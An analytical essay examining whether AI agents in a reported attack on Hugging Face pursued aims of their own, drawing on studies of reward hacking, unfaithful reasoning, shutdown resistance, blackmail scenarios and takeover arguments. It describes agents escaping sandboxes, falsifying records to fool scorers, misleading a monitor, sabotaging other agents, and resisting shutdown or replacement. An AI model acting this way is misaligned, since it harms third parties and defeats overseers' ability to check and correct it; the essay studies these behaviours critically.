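Their account is more convincing about how long such an aim lasts. Anthropic reran parts of the test in which Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package. When the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns. When the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped in only 40%. Its recent actions apparently helped keep it going. If the Hugging Face agents were similar, they were pursuing an outcome, but the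 aim belonged more to a particular run than to the model.

### Did anybody want the outcome?

The test's instructions prohibited shortcuts, so OpenAI clearly didn't want the models to cheat, let alone break into Hugging Face. But people had designed the test, included tasks that were probably impossible, and trained the models to get high scores. The attack can therefore be seen as an extreme case of reward hacking, in which the models pursued an aim that people had given them but specified badly.

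Reinforcement learning, the kind of training involved, makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In a simplified version, the model attempts the same task many times and a training program adjusts it after each attempt:

change in the tendency to act that way = α × (score − average score)

As before, α controls the size of the adjustment. Suppose a model attempts an impossible task 20 times. In 18 attempts, it admits that it can't do the task and scores 0 each time. In the other two, it searches the computer for the answer. One search fails and scores 0, while the other finds the answer and scores 1. The average score is 0.05.

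| What the model did | Attempts | Total adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted that it couldn't do the task | 18 | −0.90α |
| Searched for the answer and failed | 1 | −0.05α |
| Searched for the answer and found it | 1 | +0.95α |

Overall, training makes searching more likely and honesty less likely, even though half the searches failed. If all 20 attempts had scored 0, training would not have changed the model. In this version, an impossible task therefore affects the model only once an attempt cheats successfully.

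OpenAI found real examples when it reviewed its models' training. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a way to write files to where the library was stored, copied the original and earned a reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a specified update time on a practice website that had no way to set the time. It discovered that its browser had unlimited privileges, used them to take full control of the machine, and changed the time directly.

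This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model that led the July attack. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as agents passing each other data, also increased. OpenAI thinks these cases came from legitimate training in which models share work through an official tool and benefit from collaborating.

The diagnosis is plausible, but a trend during training doesn't prove what caused the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved and search their training data. METR also suggests removing parts of that data to see how the behaviour changes.

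Anthropic ran the closest thing to such an experiment, a simplified simulation of the attack. None of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in ways that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. This is good evidence that such training can produce this kind of attack, though it doesn't prove that such training caused the July attack.

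An aim can be an agent's own even if it came from somewhere else. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar, but their desire for it is still their own. The premise is true in the narrow sense that people set the score the agents pursued and that nobody wanted what the agents did to get it.

### Did the agents know that people would object?

The evidence that the agents knew comes from their written reasoning, which may not reveal what drives a model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole in the scoring. The models learned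 to use the loophole almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

The study mostly found that the models left out things that had influenced them, not that they invented confessions. It therefore gives more reason to doubt the motives that the Hugging Face agents gave than to doubt that they knew the company was off limits. It is hard to see why an agent would write that the user had authorised only the target server if it hadn't understood that.

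*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Some ape researchers believed their animals were forming sentences. Herbert Terrace, whose team had taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim, studied the recordings and concluded that Nim was largely copying his teachers. Summerfield and his colleagues think AI researchers are repeating the ape researchers' mistakes by relying on striking anecdotes, leaving out control conditions, and describing behaviour in words that assume a motive.

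Much of this criticism applies to METR's count of why agents joined the attack, because the investigators studied only agents that had used the message board and had no comparable group of agents with solvable tasks. The criticism applies much less to the record of what the agents did.

Anthropic has since run experiments of the kind that Summerfield and his co-authors ask for, and the results changed its view of why Claude attacked real systems. In July, the company said Claude appeared to have done so because it believed the systems were simulated. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems.

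The main experiments concerned Mythos 5, which had kept insisting that the internet was simulated.

| What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|
| Showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately | The copies took 79% of it as coming from real systems, while the model clearly did so for about 1% during the incident |
| Strengthened the evidence of a real internet just before the model committed to its plan | It said the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but acted against the target about as often |
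| Stated outright that a host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of reruns |
| Told the model that its answer about possible harm would stay private | It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, up from 13% |

Mythos 5's statements about its situation did not reliably predict its actions. It may have convinced itself that it was in a simulation because that belief allowed it to continue, although Anthropic found no evidence that it was aware of misleading anyone. Neither a knowing attack on real people nor an honest mistake fully describes what the model did.

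In the most reassuring of the earlier cases, the unreleased Claude model stopped when it realised that its target was real. It carried on in most of the reruns, so the first result may have been luck. Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so it did respond to people's wishes when it could see them.

At Hugging Face, the third premise is true of many agents, since they recognised that the attack was out of bounds. However, no person told them to stop during it. The incident is good evidence of how they treated an objection they could foresee, but we don't know what they would have done if a person had objected.

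### What "own" could mean

Suppose a manager tells a salesman to raise sales, and he starts bribing customers. Nobody gave him the goal of bribing them, so in one sense it is his own. It would be his own in a stronger sense if he kept bribing people in his next job, where he had nothing to sell. If he bribed people even when he gained nothing by it, he would be doing it for its own sake. An agent's aim can likewise be its own because:

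1. nobody specified it;
2. the agent keeps it from one task to the next;
3. the agent pursues it for its own sake, and would do so even if it led to nothing else.

The evidence shows that agents can form aims nobody specified. No person asked them to break into Hugging Face, set trip-wires for each other or try to fool a check that didn't exist.

#### Aims that last

There is much less evidence of aims that last from one task to the next. The cheating projects did outlast individual agents. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent then directed hundreds of others. But the agents METR studied were all taking the same test, so an aim that came with the test would explain this equally well.

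A model's tendencies do carry over from one job to another. Anthropic gave its models ordinary programming work that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of the sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did. A model that breaks rules whenever it gets stuck could do damage in many jobs without working towards the same outcome in all of them.

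METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, collected for its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25, the agent went beyond its task and also deceived someone or hid what it was doing. In five, the deception could have fooled a user who looked more closely. None of the agents managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs.

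METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents with hard tasks routinely overstepped or deceived in order to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

We can't infer from the list how common such behaviour is. METR chose 18 of the cases as the most interesting from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, almost all of them Anthropic's, and companies supplied two anonymously. Companies may also have missed or withheld worse cases. The finding about power predates the Hugging Face attack, but the attack is consistent with it, because the agents were mostly trying to score well.

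#### Aims for their own sake

If the July agents valued anything for its own sake, it was most likely helping other agents. They often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some described this as altruistic. But OpenAI had trained its models to work together, so the agents may have shared out of habit. Nobody has tested whether they would look for other agents to help if they had no task.

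The experiment in which copies of Claude attacked each other shows that hostile behaviour can easily arise without a hostile aim. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) explains that the three copies' goals conflicted because each had a different target language for the same program, and that none of them knew about the others at first. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

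All the models quickly treated interference from the others as deliberate. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had locked out the others and then let them back in. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see whose version of the program performed best, and the losers abandoned the task their user had given them.

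Nobody had asked for sabotage, but it served a goal a person had set. The Mythos 5 agents usually stopped the sabotage once they understood the conflict. If they had valued defeating each other for its own sake, a truce would have been much less attractive. The older models' persistence in sabotage is harder to interpret. Anthropic suspects they failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

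### Why almost any aim could lead to a search for power

An agent may seek power only because it helps achieve some other goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without careful design. It would resist being switched off and try to "break into other machines and make copies of itself", because it can't win games while it is off and more computing power would help it win. Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), reasoning that staying in operation and gaining resources are useful for almost any final goal, so very different systems could compete with us for the same resources.

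The argument shows that resources are useful, but an agent also has to consider what they cost to get. It has reason to seek a resource if

(p₁ − p₀) × V > C

where p₀ is its chance of success without the resource, p₁ is its chance with it, V is the value it places on success, and C is the cost of getting the resource, including the risk of being caught.

Suppose success (V) is worth 100 points and stealing a password subtracts 2. An agent booking a flight might raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.5% by stealing one, a gain of only half a point. An agent that can't do its task without the password might raise its chance from 0 to 10%, a gain of 10 points. The second agent has a reason to steal unless it also counts the harm to other people. This fits METR's finding that agents misbehave when tasks are hard, and it suggests that giving agents an honest way to report failure could remove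 much of their reason to misbehave.

#### Shutdown experiments

In 2025, researchers at Palisade gave models maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and still sabotaged it in seven when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept being switched off. When the two researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade later reported that some models still resisted under more explicit instructions, so confusion about the instructions probably explains much, but not all, of the behaviour.

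Another 2025 study, *Agentic Misalignment* by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, put models in a fictional company where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, though the researchers had left it few other options. In a version where the model had to consider whether it was being tested, it blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. Mythos 5 later showed the opposite pattern in Anthropic's simulations, taking severely harmful actions only when it said that at least part of its surroundings was fake. A model's statements about being in a test therefore have no single, predictable effect on its behavior.

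#### What agents did outside such scenarios

The Hugging Face attack partly supports Omohundro and Bostrom's argument. By 13 July, the agents had gained internet access, stolen login details and administrator powers over OpenAI's software service, mostly to get a better score. But they didn't try to keep all of it. METR found that when Hugging Face locked them out, one agent assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

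There is even less sign of a basic urge to survive. During experiments, several agents crashed or ended their own runs to benefit the others. In the January incident, according to Anthropic, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Both cases count against the idea that today's models have an instinct for self-preservation that would show up in any situation. They don't refute Bostrom's argument, under which a system has a reason to keep running only while that serves its goal.

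### A warning, or a badly run test?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, sees July as a major warning and thinks we may not get another one this clear. She says it feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting group inside an AI company within six months. Such a group could bring in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed over more of its work, the group could gain control of how the next models were built.

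Her "halfway" is an impression, since nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. Her point about concealment is better supported. The July agents falsified their records to fool a scorer, but human investigators read the same records, and the agents could have used similar methods against people if that had been their goal.

The weak point in her forecast is motive. A hidden group of agents would need a goal that took months to reach, and the July agents were trying to pass a test. The argument from resources suggests one possible motive, since an agent with a hard, year-long task would have a reason to stay in place for the year. Companies want agents that can do longer jobs, so this is a realistic concern.

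Anthropic's results give some reason to doubt that agents' motives are getting steadily worse. In a simulated hacking test that could only be solved by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Even the lower two rates are high, though the program running the simulation actively tried to provoke bad behaviour.

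Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would look for the failure in how people deployed the system. They argued in 2024 that safety isn't a property of a model, because the same model can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they add that people won't trust a system with important decisions until it has worked reliably on less important ones, so a system that pursued its orders recklessly would fail early. They favour ordinary engineering controls, such as giving each system only the access it needs.

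Evidence from July supports much of this. OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems far less often with the setup that customers use, and in preliminary tests the company's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. However, the attack on Hugging Face happened before the main model's release, so testing a system before trusting it doesn't prevent harm if the system can reach the internet during the test.

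A model's own tendencies can also undermine the controls around it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

If Cotra is right, investigators should start to find agents hiding from people during ordinary work. Anthropic has since searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found nothing as serious as the four incidents it already knew about. That favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view for now, but Claude did the second stage of the search, and the same kind of reasoning that fooled the monitor could have misled it too.
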